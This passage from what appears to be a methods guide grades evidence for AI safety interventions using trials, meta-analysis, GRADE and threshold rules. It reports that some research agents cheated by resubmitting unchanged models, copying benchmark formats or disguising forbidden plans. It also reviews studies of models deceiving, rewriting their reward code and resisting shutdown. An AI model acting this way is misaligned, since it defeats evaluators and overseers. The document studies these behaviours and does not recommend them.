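Researchers can correct for this with little extra work by testing the winning method again on questions that had no role in choosing it, and reporting the second score. A panel should ignore the first score if it has the second. If it has only the first, it should at least ask how many methods the researchers tried.

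### Trials with people

Some interventions work only by affecting what people manage to do. For example, a filter meant to stop amateurs from getting help with a biological weapon should be judged by how far the amateurs get. Researchers could test such a filter by giving half of a group of volunteers a chatbot with the filter and the other half the same chatbot without it, then asking everyone to plan a harmless task that needs similar skills.

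*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) gives 33 guidelines for trials that measure how access to AI affects people, and most of the advice also suits a trial of a filter. The guidelines fall under five principles: construct validity, internal validity, external validity, statistical conclusion validity and transparency. **Statistical conclusion validity** is whether the data are strong enough to support the claimed effect. Transparency lets other people see what the researchers did and repeat it.

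The paper lists several ways in which AI can spoil a randomised trial. Participants may use a chatbot they aren't supposed to have, or share answers with colleagues in the other group. The company may update the model halfway through. Researchers can reduce these problems by fixing the model version, monitoring what participants use, and assigning whole teams to each group instead of individuals if team members talk to each other.

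Suppose the filter lowers the share of volunteers who succeed from 40% to 20%, but 30% of the filtered group secretly use an unfiltered chatbot at home. That group's success rate will be 26%, so the measured reduction is 14 points instead of 20. The researchers should still count everyone in their assigned group. The volunteers who cheated may be the most determined ones, and excluding them would compromise the trial under the clearinghouse's rules. The 14-point figure may even be more useful here, because real attackers can switch chatbots too.

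The guidelines also require new causal claims to meet a threshold of p < 0.005, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large less than once in 200 trials. Many fields accept once in 20 (p < 0.05). Keeping the same 80% chance of detecting a real effect under the stricter threshold takes about 70% more participants, so a trial that needed 200 people would need 340. Trials that need volunteers with rare skills may be unable to recruit that many. A panel could give the middle grade to a well-run trial that meets only p < 0.05.

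### Grade rules for AI experiments

A panel could adapt the three grades like this:

- **Without reservations:** the study compares identical copies or randomly assigned groups, uses several seeds for each, and accounts for every run. The result comes from a held-out test, people have checked any AI judge, and the researchers measured side effects precisely enough to detect a loss that would matter.
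- **With reservations:** the comparison is sound but something else on that list is missing, and the missing part is unlikely to explain the whole effect. Careful studies of laws also belong here.
- **Does not meet standards:** there is no fair comparison, or the effect could easily come from the choice of test, the discarded runs or the selection of a winner.

### Grading the automated-researchers study

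Chen and colleagues' paper on AI agents that devise training methods is a good test of these rules because it is careful in some places and weak in others.

For each of ten kinds of bad behaviour, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel and shared their results on a leaderboard. The agents trained small open-weight models with two to seven billion parameters. Chen and colleagues chose the models that had the most room to improve, so the gains may be smaller in models that already behave well.

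The agents tried to raise a combined score on three to five benchmarks. The score was a geometric mean, which is zero if any one benchmark fails to improve, so a method couldn't win by doing well on a single test. Each agent also had to describe its method in writing before seeing any results, which stopped it from inventing a rationale afterwards.

The untreated model is a fair comparison, but each leaderboard score comes from one trained model, so a lucky random seed could explain part of a winner's lead.

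The operating system blocked the agents from accessing the held-out benchmark's data. On that benchmark, the method at the top of the leaderboard beat the untreated model for all ten behaviours, which is strong evidence that the methods have a real effect.

For the later tests, the researchers chose the leading method with the best held-out score. That score is also slightly inflated, though much less than the leaderboard score. On average, the highest-scoring of three equally good methods will look about 0.85 standard deviations better than it is.

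In the Petri audits, another AI model talks to the trained model for one, three or five turns, and a judge scores the worst thing the trained model did on a scale from 1 (safe) to 10. Models trained with the chosen methods scored better than untreated models for almost every behaviour and conversation length, and these scores were not used to choose the methods.

The audits also suggest that the benchmarks exaggerate the gains. The best method for reducing deception closed 82% of the gap to a perfect score on the benchmarks that guided the search. In three-turn audits, the reported method lowered the deception score from 7.5 to about 5.7, which is 28% of the way to the safest score. The two scales measure different things, but the improvement in the audits was much smaller than the four-fifths drop in deception that a company might expect from the benchmarks.

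A method from the middle of the deception leaderboard did as well in the audits as the winner, scoring 5.4. Chen and colleagues suggest that the benchmarks, or the small models, may have reached their limits. Noise in the leaderboard scores could also explain the result, since many of the differences near the top would then be due to luck.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted as both auditor and judge. The researchers did a useful check of each benchmark by inspecting about 25 examples and 25 answers by hand. A panel would also want people to rescore a sample of the audit conversations.

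**Larger models.** The researchers applied each chosen method to one model 1.8 to 4.7 times the size of the original. The gains persisted on the held-out benchmark, and the treated models also did better in the audits. These tests required new training runs, so lucky seeds are much less likely to explain the results. How well the methods would work in still larger models is a question about transfer.

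The results of the three other searches deserve a lower grade than those of the main study. In all three, the agents were trying to improve the Petri score itself, so it can't also serve as a held-out test. One was the week-long search on a model with 72 billion parameters, where the average Petri score fell from 6.54 to 4.30. Another used a model with 32 billion parameters, where the average fell from 6.20 to 4.92. Only three of the ten behaviours in these two searches (deception, sycophancy and concealing uncertainty) were also in the main study. In the third search, Claude Sonnet 5 brought an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released model.

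As a human baseline, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who had worked in AI safety for 2.5 years on average and had up to eight hours for each idea. The ideas covered seven of the ten behaviours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

The comparison isn't fair to the humans, who couldn't test and improve their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 attempts, against about four human ideas per behaviour. If all the ideas were equally good, luck alone would put the agents ahead by at least 1.6 standard deviations of noise. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison.

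A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods (2.4%) for cheating, and the researchers excluded them. In 26 cases an agent had resubmitted an unchanged model. Other agents copied the format of a benchmark or disguised a forbidden plan. Only one of the 39 reached the top three of its leaderboard, so the exclusions hardly affect the results. The monitor may have missed some cheating, but an agent that secretly imitated the benchmarks it knew about would gain little in the Petri audits.

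**Loss of capability.** This is the weakest part. The researchers tested general knowledge, school mathematics and instruction following, with 200 or 300 questions for each. They rejected a method only if the 95% confidence interval for its score (the range of plausible true values) lay entirely below the untreated model's interval. With so few questions, the score had to drop by more than about 11 to 13 points for a method to be rejected. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the check can rule out a collapse but can't show that capability is unchanged.

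The score for following instructions fell for all ten reported methods. If the true change were zero, the chance of all ten falling would be roughly one in a thousand. For five of the methods, including the deception method, the score fell by 9.5 to 12 points.

The check was also less sensitive than it needed to be. Two separate intervals stop overlapping only when the difference is about 1.4 times as large as an ordinary test of the difference would require. An ordinary test would probably have flagged all five of those methods, since it would have picked up drops of eight or nine points. Asking more questions would also have made the check more sensitive.

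The claim that these methods reduce bad behaviour in the small models should get the middle grade. The comparison is sound and the held-out results all point the same way, but the study didn't repeat its runs with different seeds, and the size of the effect varies a lot between tests. The claim that the methods largely preserve capability doesn't meet the standard, at least for following instructions. Neither does the claim that the agents are better than experienced researchers at finding methods. A company could reasonably try the deception method, but it should first measure what the method does to its own model's usefulness.

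### ECAISA and STREAM

A panel can only grade what researchers disclose. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposes a code called ECAISA that sets out what a safety paper should disclose and how others should check it. It has eight principles:

1. Release the code, data and tests, or explain what is missing and why.
2. Report failures as well as successes, and declare funding and conflicts of interest.
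3. Make claims no stronger than the evidence.
4. Have someone independent verify the main claim.
5. Keep lasting, labelled versions of the data and models.
6. Organise serious attempts to break the result.
7. List the assumptions, the known gaps and the remaining risks.
8. Explain what the result does and doesn't mean for people who have decisions to make.

A reader scores a paper 0, 1 or 2 on each principle. Exploratory work has to meet only a few of the requirements, while claims that support a decision to release a model have to meet all of them.

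In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, Navaie found that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external red team for its central claim. The sample was small and one person did all the scoring, but the 95% confidence interval for the share of papers citing such a check is 0% to 27.8%, so independent checks are probably uncommon in this kind of research.

There is less evidence that different readers would give the same scores. Navaie scored eight well-known papers, and a second person scored three of them, giving 24 pairs of scores. The two readers agreed on about 20 pairs, with a weighted kappa of 0.79, a measure that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. With so few pairs, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be from 64% to 93%, and the range is probably wider because all the pairs come from three papers.

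Navaie writes that independent verification scored near zero in every group of papers, but the table of scores shows averages of 0.75 to 1 out of 2 in three of the four groups. Uncertainty accounting did score zero in every group.

ECAISA would be useful to a panel as a checklist, but there is no evidence yet that high-scoring papers are more often right. Chen and colleagues' paper would score fairly well on the first principle because they published their code and benchmarks. It would get at most partial credit for independent verification until another team repeats the work.

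STREAM, a reporting standard from 2025, has a narrower purpose. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, it sets criteria in six areas for reporting tests of AI models, starting with tests for chemical and biological threats, and excludes randomised trials with people. A report that follows STREAM should save a panel a lot of correspondence with the researchers, but a fully reported study can still get a low grade.

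## Combining the studies into one rating

Suppose a panel has graded four studies of a training method that should stop chat models from answering harmful requests, even when an attacker disguises them. These are invented studies, but a real panel could easily meet the same pattern:

| Study | Models trained | Test | Fall in harmful answers | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Two small models from different companies | Several kinds of new attack | 12 points | 7 to 17 |
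| B | One small model | One kind of new attack | 9 points | 4 to 14 |
| C | One large model | Several kinds of new attack | 1 point | −4 to 6 |
| D | One small model | The developer's own benchmark | 20 points | 15 to 25 |

Each study uses 400 harmful requests to compare several trained copies of a model with several untreated copies. The intervals allow for chance differences between copies. The effect is the percentage-point drop in the share of requests the models answer. In study D, the company that sells the method built the benchmark from the same attacks it used in training. The panel's protocol covers chat models of all sizes and sets five points as the smallest reduction that matters.

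### Why counting positive studies misleads

Three of the four studies found a statistically significant benefit, meaning that the confidence interval excludes zero. Concluding from this that the method works would be **vote counting**, which statisticians have good reasons to distrust.

Counting how many studies found a significant benefit can mislead, partly because small studies often miss real effects. Suppose a method works, but each study is so small that it has only a 40% chance of detecting the benefit. The chance that most of ten such studies find a significant benefit is 17%. With 50 studies it is about 6%, so the count becomes more misleading as studies are added.

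*Core GRADE 4* (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a medical case of this kind. Six trials tested whether colostrum, the first milk after a birth, helps premature babies reach full feeds sooner. The four trials with a low risk of bias together suggested a gain of 4.2 days, and the two with a high risk suggested 3.5 days. Neither result was statistically significant, so a vote count of significant results would be zero out of two. Pooling all six trials gave a significant gain of 3.6 days, with a confidence interval from 0.3 to 6.8 days.

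The method that combined those trials is **meta-analysis**, which averages the effects and gives more weight to precise studies:

weight = 1 / (standard error)²

combined effect = sum of (weight × effect) / sum of weights

The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate. It is about 2.6 points for each of the four invented studies, so they all get the same weight. Their combined effect is 10.5 points, with an interval from 8 to 13.

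An average can mislead too. *Core GRADE 3* (Guyatt, Schandelmaier and colleagues, 2025) compares two hypothetical sets of four trials. In each set, two trials have significant results, and the treatment lowers the risk by about a quarter on average. In the first set, the estimated reduction is between 24% and 29% in every trial. In the second, the estimated risk falls by more than half in two trials and rises by 17% and 25% in the other two. The vote count and the average are almost the same for both sets, but a doctor would get a consistent answer only from the first.

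Neither method can include unpublished results. Guyatt, Wang and colleagues cite 74 antidepressant trials registered with the US drug regulator, which judged 38 of them positive. Journals published 37 of those 38. Of the other 36 trials, 22 were never published and 11 were published as if they were positive. Counting only the published trials would therefore give 48 positive results out of 51 (94%), when the true share was 38 out of 74 (51%).

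Counting successful studies also exaggerates the evidence when a rule requires only one or two successes. If a method does nothing, each study has a 2.5% chance of finding a significant benefit by luck. The chance that at least one of 20 studies does so is 40%, and the chance that at least two do is 9%.

US federal clearinghouses had few defences against selective publication in October 2020. Six of the ten considered replication, and four of these checked whether at least two studies had found a significant benefit. Only two considered whether researchers had registered a study in advance, and none considered whether they had shared data or code. Most did not use meta-analysis. Under such rules, a developer could run many trials, publish the best two and get a high rating. Besides asking about failed experiments, an AI safety panel should probably rerun a developer's code when that takes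 little time or money.

### Threshold rules

The simplest formal way to combine studies is to set a list of requirements and check whether any study meets them all. The best-known example comes from the Every Student Succeeds Act (ESSA), a US education law. REL Midwest's *Aligning Evidence-based Clearinghouses with the ESSA Tiers of Evidence* (2018) gives these requirements for the top tier, called "strong":

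1. There is a well-designed and well-run randomised study.
2. It found a statistically significant benefit on a relevant outcome.
3. It had a large sample, of at least 350 students or at least 50 groups of ten or more.
4. It covered more than one site.
5. No sound study found harm that overrides the benefit.

The students studied must also be similar to the students the school wants to help. This matters most for results that hold only in some settings.

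The second tier, "moderate", includes randomised trials that lost many participants, as well as quasi-experiments. The third, "promising", covers correlational studies with statistical controls, along with sound trials that are too small or use only one site. A careful trial with 300 students can therefore get the same rating as a correlational study. The fourth tier requires only a well-specified explanation of why the programme should work and a study that is under way or planned.

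The law leaves much to interpretation. Johns Hopkins University runs Evidence for ESSA, a website that applies the tiers to school programmes. Its *Standards and Procedures* (third version, June 2026) accepts two schools as a multi-site sample, whereas REL Midwest defines a site as a school district, locality or state. Two schools in the same town would therefore count as multi-site under the first definition but not the second.

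Earlier versions generally put retrospective quasi-experiments in the third tier. In the new version, a study can reach the second tier if the researchers started with everyone who had a score before the programme, because readers can then see how many people dropped out. If they started with only those who also had a score afterwards, the study can reach only the third tier.

A study of an AI reporting law would face the same problem if it included only companies that were still reporting at the end, since the companies with the worst records might have closed or stopped reporting. Studies based entirely on public totals can't be rated above the third tier either, and they need an independent evaluator who follows rules set in advance. Much of the research on AI laws will probably face this limit because it will rely on public incident counts.

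The hardest part of applying the tiers to AI is deciding what counts as a student. If each test request counts as one, almost any benchmark has the required 350. But requests to one model are like students with one teacher, because a quirk of the model affects all its answers. If each trained copy of the model counts as a class, meeting the alternative requirement of 50 groups would mean training 50 copies, which is affordable for a small model but very expensive for a large one.

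The panel in the example takes the easier reading, which treats requests as students and models as schools. Study A then meets every requirement, and the method is in the top tier. Study D is ineligible because Evidence for ESSA doesn't accept a test that closely matches what the programme taught.

Study C does not change the tier, so the label would still be "strong". Under the new rules, a null result does not count as a negative effect, so only a significant harm could override study A. The website would include study C in the average effect, which falls to 7.3 points and is a useful correction if people read it.

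Another clearinghouse, Top Tier Evidence, covered all areas of social policy and treated null results differently. According to REL Midwest, it required that no well-run randomised trial had found harm or no effect. Study C could block the top rating under that rule. This seems a better rule for AI safety, where a failure on a large model may matter more than a success on a small one, but a study too small to detect a benefit shouldn't be able to block the top rating.

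The rules can also reward a programme for its best outcome. When Evidence for ESSA rates social and emotional learning, it gives each group of outcomes the highest tier that any outcome in the group achieves, even if the others show small or negative effects. A training method that did nothing would have a 22% chance of showing at least one significant benefit if it were tested on ten unrelated benchmarks.

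### GRADE

GRADE, the rating scheme from medicine, judges how confident a panel can be in a particular claim about the effect. Its developers published a simplified version, Core GRADE, in a series of seven articles in 2025. The procedure is roughly as follows:

1. Choose whether to rate the claim that there is any effect, or the claim that the effect is large enough to matter.
2. Start at high certainty for randomised trials and at low certainty for other studies.
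3. Lower the rating for risk of bias, inconsistency, indirectness, imprecision or publication bias.
4. Consider raising it if the studies were not randomised but were otherwise sound, and the effect is very large or grows with the dose.
5. Finish at high, moderate, low or very low certainty.

The threshold chosen in the first step can change the result, as with the red-teaming question. *Core GRADE 2* (Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of steroids for pneumonia, which prevented 29 deaths per 1,000 patients (interval 6 to 52). If the threshold is five deaths per 1,000, the rating stays high as long as there are no other problems, but if it is ten, the rating drops a level.

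For the invented studies, the panel rates the claim that the method reduces harmful answers by at least five points. GRADE has no official starting level for experiments on copies of a model, but starting at high is reasonable here because the copies were identical before training. A study of an AI law would start at low.

**Risk of bias.** The panel first sorts the studies into low and high risk. Only study D is at high risk, and it has a quarter of the weight. If high-risk studies had most of the weight (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues suggest at least 55% or more than 65%), the panel would normally include all the studies and lower the rating. Because low-risk studies have most of the weight here, the panel compares the two groups' results. Study D found a fall of 20 points, while the others found an average fall of 7.3, so the panel drops study D and doesn't lower the rating. If the results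 had been similar, the panel would have kept all four studies and still not lowered the rating.

The reviewers applied the same rule when asking whether steroids shorten hospital stays for pneumonia. Six trials at high risk of bias suggested a reduction of 4.4 days, but three low-risk trials, which had most of the patients, suggested one day, so the reviewers used only the low-risk trials. The rule suits AI safety, where developers often test their own methods, because reviewers check whether a flaw changed the results instead of assuming that it did.

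**Inconsistency.** The intervals for studies A and C don't overlap, and the estimates fall on both sides of the five-point threshold. The rating therefore drops from high to moderate. If the panel had predicted in its protocol that the method would work less well on large models, it could have tested that explanation and perhaps rated small and large models separately.

The panel doesn't lower the rating for indirectness, because the three remaining studies include small and large chat models, which are the systems the question is about. It would lower the rating if the question were about agents that can spend money.

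The average of studies A, B and C has an interval from 4.4 to 10.2 points. A calculation that lets the true effect differ between models gives a wider interval, from about 1 to 14. Both intervals include values below five, so the rating drops one level for imprecision, from moderate to low. It could drop two levels if the interval included both an important benefit and an important harm.

A panel should suspect **publication bias** when all the studies are small and the seller paid for most of them. Guyatt, Wang and colleagues give the example of 11 industry-sponsored trials of a haemorrhoid treatment, none with more than 234 participants. In the invented case, independent researchers ran all three remaining studies and nobody knows of any missing ones, so the rating stays at low.

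The result is low certainty that the method reduces harmful answers by at least five points, but the same evidence gets a much better rating for the claim that there is some reduction. All three estimates and the whole interval around their average are above zero, so a panel could leave that claim at high certainty. I would be more cautious, because study C by itself is compatible with no benefit on large models.

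The reasons for raising a rating matter mostly for laws and other interventions that researchers can't randomise. Guyatt and colleagues suggest considering raising the rating one level if the intervention at least halves or doubles the risk, and two levels if it changes the risk more than fivefold, because hidden differences between groups rarely explain effects that large. For example, babies who slept on their fronts had about 4.5 times the odds of sudden infant death, which would justify raising the rating one level.

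A benefit that grows with the dose also makes a causal link more likely, but a third factor can produce the same pattern. Early studies found more pancreatic cancer among people who drank more coffee. The cause was smoking, since heavier smokers also drank more coffee. Similarly, companies that do more safety testing may have fewer accidents because they also hire more careful engineers.

GRADEpro's *GRADE Handbook* gives a third reason to raise a rating, which Core GRADE leaves out. A panel can do so if other likely influences would have made the effect look smaller. For example, if reported accidents fell after a reporting law even though companies had begun reporting a larger share of them, the true fall was probably larger than the measured one.

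### Weakest-dimension rules

GRADE lets a study with a flaw contribute to the result. A stricter approach limits a study's rating by its worst failing, on the grounds that a large sample can't rescue a test that measures the wrong thing. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, use a rule of this kind. (Risto Uuk also led the 2024 survey of 76 experts on AI safety measures.)

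Raters score each study as "reasonable", "proceed with caution" or "insufficient" on construct validity, external validity and **content validity**, which is whether the test covers all the important parts of what it is meant to measure. Any "insufficient" score makes the study "speculative". Otherwise, the study counts as strong evidence if it has at least two "reasonable" scores and weak evidence if it has fewer.

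The raters then combine the studies:

- The overall rating is strong if at least one study is strong and no strong or weak study points the other way.
- It is weak if the best evidence is weak and mostly points one way.
- It is speculative if every study is speculative, or if studies of similar strength are about evenly split.

In the invented case, study A is weak evidence for the method because it covers only two small models. Study B is downgraded to speculative for insufficient external validity, since it used one model and one kind of attack. Study D is also speculative because its benchmark may measure only what the model memorized in training. Study C is weak evidence against the method. That leaves weak evidence from one study on each side, so the overall rating is speculative.

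| Method of combining | Result for the same four studies | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Vote count | Three out of four positive | It ignores size and quality |
| ESSA tiers | Strong | Study A meets every requirement |
| GRADE, for a fall of at least five points | Low certainty | The studies disagree and the interval is too wide |
| GRADE, for any fall | Up to high certainty | All three sound studies have estimates above zero |
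| Weakest dimension | Speculative | Studies A and C point in opposite directions |

GRADE is probably the most useful of these for a company deciding whether to use the method, because it ties the rating to an effect of a stated size, but it also takes the most judgment. The tiers are easier to apply consistently and would work for a first pass through hundreds of methods, as long as nobody takes "strong" to guarantee that a method works on large models. The weakest-dimension rule suits a field with many doubtful tests, but it wastes evidence. Study B is a fair experiment on a narrow question, yet under this rule it counts no more than study D.

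### An appraisal of the evidence on loss of control

Uuk and colleagues applied their rule to existing AI safety research to judge how good the evidence is that AI systems have properties that could lead to a loss of control. They define loss of control as developers no longer being able to reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour. Companies that follow the European Union's code of practice for the most capable AI models have to assess four systemic risks, and loss of control is one of them.

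From earlier writing on how such a loss might happen, they took eight properties:

- **Agency** is the ability to make plans and carry them out independently.
- **Autonomous replication** is the ability of a model to copy itself and keep the copies running.
- **Goal misgeneralisation** is the pursuit of a goal that fitted the training but is wrong elsewhere.
- **Persuasion** is the ability to change people's minds.
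- **Reward hacking** is the exploitation of flaws in the score that guides training.
- **Self-preservation** is resistance to being shut down.
- **Situational awareness** is the ability to use knowledge of itself and its circumstances, such as whether it is in a test.
- **Strategic deception** is creating false beliefs in pursuit of some other aim.

The 19 studies came from existing surveys and online searches up to August 2025. The selection favoured influential work, so it probably includes too many striking positive results. Some studies covered more than one property, so there were 25 study-property pairs to score.

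Three of the authors scored every pair on the three kinds of validity and settled differences by majority vote. All three agreed on 60% of the 75 scores, and two agreed on nearly all the rest. Their kappa was 0.24, far below the 0.60 that the What Works Clearinghouse asks of human raters. Gwet's AC1, which is less sensitive to lopsided scores, was 0.67.

The two figures differ because 79% of the individual scores were "proceed with caution", which raises the agreement expected by chance and so lowers kappa. The raters broadly agreed, but their scale did little to separate better studies from worse ones.

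The three raters also weren't fully independent. AI models had listed possible problems with each study, and the raters may have seen those lists before they finished scoring. All three also name the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organization, as an affiliation, although most of the ratings came out weak.

The table shows how many studies pointed each way, the resulting rating, and the ratings Uuk and colleagues think a stricter or more lenient rater would give. "Plausible" means the evidence suggests the property is present, and "implausible" means the evidence points against it.

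| Property | Studies for | Studies against | Rating | Stricter scoring | More lenient scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | 3 | 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Highly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | 1 | 1 | Speculative | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralisation | 1 | 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | 2 | 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
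| Reward hacking | 2 | 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | 2 | 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness | 3 | 3 | Weakly implausible | Highly implausible | Weakly plausible |
| Strategic deception | 6 | 1 | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible | Highly plausible |

These counts include four speculative studies, all on the "for" side: one each for agency and situational awareness, and two for strategic deception.

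Uuk and colleagues summarise the evidence for loss of control as "weakly plausible". The phrase describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not the probability of the event. They don't calculate a combined rating from the eight properties, because nobody has a tested model of how the properties would work together.

The same label can cover very different amounts of evidence. Goal misgeneralisation has one study, whose results may partly reflect random or inconsistent behaviour. Strategic deception has seven, and it is the only property that stays weakly plausible under stricter scoring. But most of the deception experiments told the models to pursue a goal that called for deception, or strongly nudged them towards it, so they are better evidence that models can deceive than that they would do so unprompted.

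The evidence on reward hacking has a similar limit. In one of the two experiments, models were trained on tasks that were increasingly easy to cheat at, and some then rewrote the code that calculated their reward. They did this in fewer than 1% of new trials, but further training against cheating didn't eliminate it. The experiment doesn't show how often models would do this without first being trained on such tasks.

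Situational awareness has the least stable rating. The main difficulty is that a model may recognise a public test because it has seen the questions before, without understanding that it is being tested. Phuong and colleagues dealt with this best, and found that models failed the tasks. Their study was the only one of the 25 pairs to count as strong evidence.

Stricter scoring increases confidence in the verdict on situational awareness, probably because a strict rater would reduce the positive studies to "speculative", leaving nothing to count against the one strong negative study. That study was rated "reasonable" for both construct and content validity by two votes to one, so a single changed vote on either would have made it weak evidence. The written rules also don't fully cover the original rating, because they include no method for weighing a strong study against weak ones with the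 opposite result.

The stricter and more lenient ratings are also a weaker test than they appear. They are the authors' estimates, made with help from an AI model, of how other raters might reasonably differ, rather than scores from new raters. They also all use the same rules for combining studies. A panel that adopts the method should try different rules as well as different scores.

None of the 25 pairs scored "reasonable" for external validity; 24 got "proceed with caution" and one got "insufficient". Some of the weaknesses behind these ratings can be fixed, for example by testing more models under more realistic conditions. But Uuk and colleagues point out that realistic tests of the most dangerous properties could be irresponsible. For example, nobody should release a model on the open internet to see whether it can spread. A rule that requires realistic tests may therefore keep the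 rating for such a property low even if the danger is real.

The appraisal rates evidence of a risk, and its studies don't show whether any safeguard works. A panel that adapted the rules to safeguards would need to add a comparison group and an effect size. It would also have to treat weak ratings differently. Weak evidence that a model can deceive its developers is a reason to test it further, but developers would have little reason to rely on a filter if the evidence that it stops deception were weak.

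The ratings are also out of date, because the studies cover models released up to mid-2025 and the best models of late 2026 are far more capable. Autonomous replication is rated "speculative" because two experiments on those older models gave conflicting results, so a company shouldn't apply that rating to a model it is about to release.

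## Rating a result that holds only in some settings

Suppose researchers add a safety instruction to a chat model, and harmful answers fall by 10 percentage points in English and by 5 in Thai, each with a standard error of 4. The English result is statistically significant (95% confidence interval about 2 to 18), and the Thai result isn't (about −3 to 13). Many readers would conclude that the instruction works in English but not in Thai.

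A **local result** is a finding that holds for some models, languages or tasks but not others. Before rating one, a panel has to work out why the results differ between settings. The cause may be chance, a real difference in the effect, a gap in what the researchers tested, or a fault in the measurement.

### Checking the four explanations

Chance is the easiest to check. A **test of interaction** compares the two effects with each other instead of comparing each one with zero:

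z = (10 − 5) / √(4² + 4²) = 0.88

If the instruction worked equally well in both languages, chance would still produce a gap at least this large about 38% of the time. These results are therefore not good evidence that it works less well in Thai, even though only the English result is significant. They are not good evidence that it works equally well either, because they are so noisy that only a gap of more than 11 points would be significant.

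The more settings a study tests, the more likely it is that at least one will give a misleading result by chance. Suppose the instruction truly lowers harmful answers by 5 points in each of 16 languages, and each estimate has a standard error of 4 points. There is an 83% chance that the estimate for at least one language will show a rise in harmful answers.

A real difference is harder to establish. If the instruction works less well in Thai, the gap should appear again when researchers repeat the experiment with new requests. The gap should also have an explanation, such as that the model was trained on little Thai text and often loses track of the instruction. Researchers can test that separately, for example by asking the model in Thai what its instructions are.

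If researchers tested an instruction only in English, "it works in English" is accurate, but a reader may take it to mean that the instruction fails in other languages. Listing every language, model and task in the study and marking the rest as untested helps prevent this misreading. A lack of evidence about Thai makes any claim that covers Thai less certain, but it isn't evidence that the instruction fails in Thai.

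The difference may also come from measurement error. Suppose the AI judge that scores the answers catches 90% of the harmful ones in English but only 45% in Thai. A true fall of 11 points in both languages would then look like a fall of about 10 points in English and 5 in Thai. People who read both languages should check the judge by scoring a blind sample of answers in each.

Even with a perfect judge, the wrong scale can create a misleading gap between settings. If harmful answers fall from 20% to 10% in English and from 10% to 5% in Thai, the drop in percentage points is twice as large in English, but the instruction has halved harmful answers in both languages.

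### When to believe a subgroup effect

Statisticians call a difference in effect between kinds of setting a **subgroup effect**. Medical researchers have learned to distrust these, because anyone who divides the data in enough ways will find one. A panel should ask:

1. Did the researchers predict the difference, including its direction, before they saw the results?
2. Did they test only a few possible differences?
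3. Does a test of interaction make chance an unlikely explanation?
4. Did they compare the settings within one study?
5. Has the difference appeared again in other studies?
6. Is there separate evidence for the reason they give?

Comparing settings within one study is more reliable than comparing them across studies, because nearly everything else stays the same. If one team reports a large effect in English and another reports a small effect in Thai, the two teams probably also used different models, requests and judges. A plausible explanation for why an effect differs between settings counts for little without separate evidence, since people can usually think of one once they know the result.

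If the answer to all six questions is yes, the panel can rate the two kinds of setting separately. If only the test of interaction supports a difference between them, that difference is worth another study but doesn't yet justify separate ratings.

### What five models tell us about a sixth

Suppose researchers apply one training method to five models and give them all the same safety test. The failure rate falls by 24, 20, 16 and 4 percentage points in four of the models and rises by 4 points in the fifth. Each estimate has a standard error of 3 points. A company wants to use the method on a sixth model.

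The average reduction is easy:

mean = (24 + 20 + 16 + 4 − 4) / 5 = 12

To see whether chance could explain the spread, the panel takes each model's distance from the mean, squares it and adds up the results:

144 + 64 + 16 + 64 + 256 = 544

Dividing 544 by the squared standard error, 9, gives 60.4, a statistic called **Cochran's Q**. If the method worked equally well in all five models, Q would typically be about 4. Chance would produce a value of 60 or more far less than once in a billion tries, so the effects do differ.

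The variance of the five results is 544 / 4 = 136. Chance error accounts for 9 of this, and the remaining 127 is the **heterogeneity**, which statisticians write as τ² (tau squared). Its square root, 11.3 points, is the typical distance between one model's true effect and the average.

The panel can now calculate a confidence interval for the average effect:

standard error of the mean = √(136 / 5) = 5.2

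confidence interval = 12 ± 1.96 × 5.2, or about 2 to 22

A **prediction interval** gives the range in which the effect in one new model should fall. It has to allow for the uncertainty about the average and also for the differences between models:

prediction interval = 12 ± 3.18 × √(127 + 5.2²), or about −28 to 52

The multiplier rises from 1.96 to 3.18 because five models give only a rough idea of how much models vary. It comes from a t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which is the number of models minus two. (Some statisticians would use a larger multiplier for the average as well. With 2.78, the confidence interval becomes −2 to 26, so even a positive average is less secure than it first looked.)

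On these figures, there is about a one in five chance that the method makes the sixth model worse, and about a three in ten chance that the gain is below five points. Someone who reads only "12 points, 95% confidence interval 2 to 22" might instead expect the model to improve by at least 2 points.

Testing more models would be of limited help in predicting the result for a new one. With 50 models and the same spread, the confidence interval would shrink to about 9 to 15, but the prediction interval would still run from −11 to 35. The company would learn much more by testing the sixth model itself. In a combined estimate for that model, one result with a standard error of 3 should get about 94% of the weight, and the other five results together about 6%.

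It would also help to know why the method failed in two of the five models. If those two are the largest, size could explain the failures, but there would be a one in ten chance of this pattern even if size made no difference, because there are ten ways to pick two models out of five. If the panel checks five unrelated traits that each pick out two models, such as size, developer and release date, the chance that at least one matches the failures by coincidence is 41%.

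### How far results travel in development economics

Economists who study aid programmes have much more data on this problem than AI safety researchers do. *How Much Can We Generalize From Impact Evaluations?* (Vivalt, 2019) used 635 evaluations of 20 kinds of programme, including school meals, bed nets and small loans. Someone who used the existing studies of a programme to predict whether a similar study would find a benefit or a harm would typically be right 67% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin flip.

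Chance error made up only 9% of the variation between results, so most of the disagreement would remain even if every study were very large. One could predict the direction of the effect at least 90% of the time for only three combinations of intervention and outcome: bed nets and malaria, conditional cash payments and school enrolment, and text-message reminders and attendance. Predictions for most outcomes of small loans and financial education were barely better than guesses.

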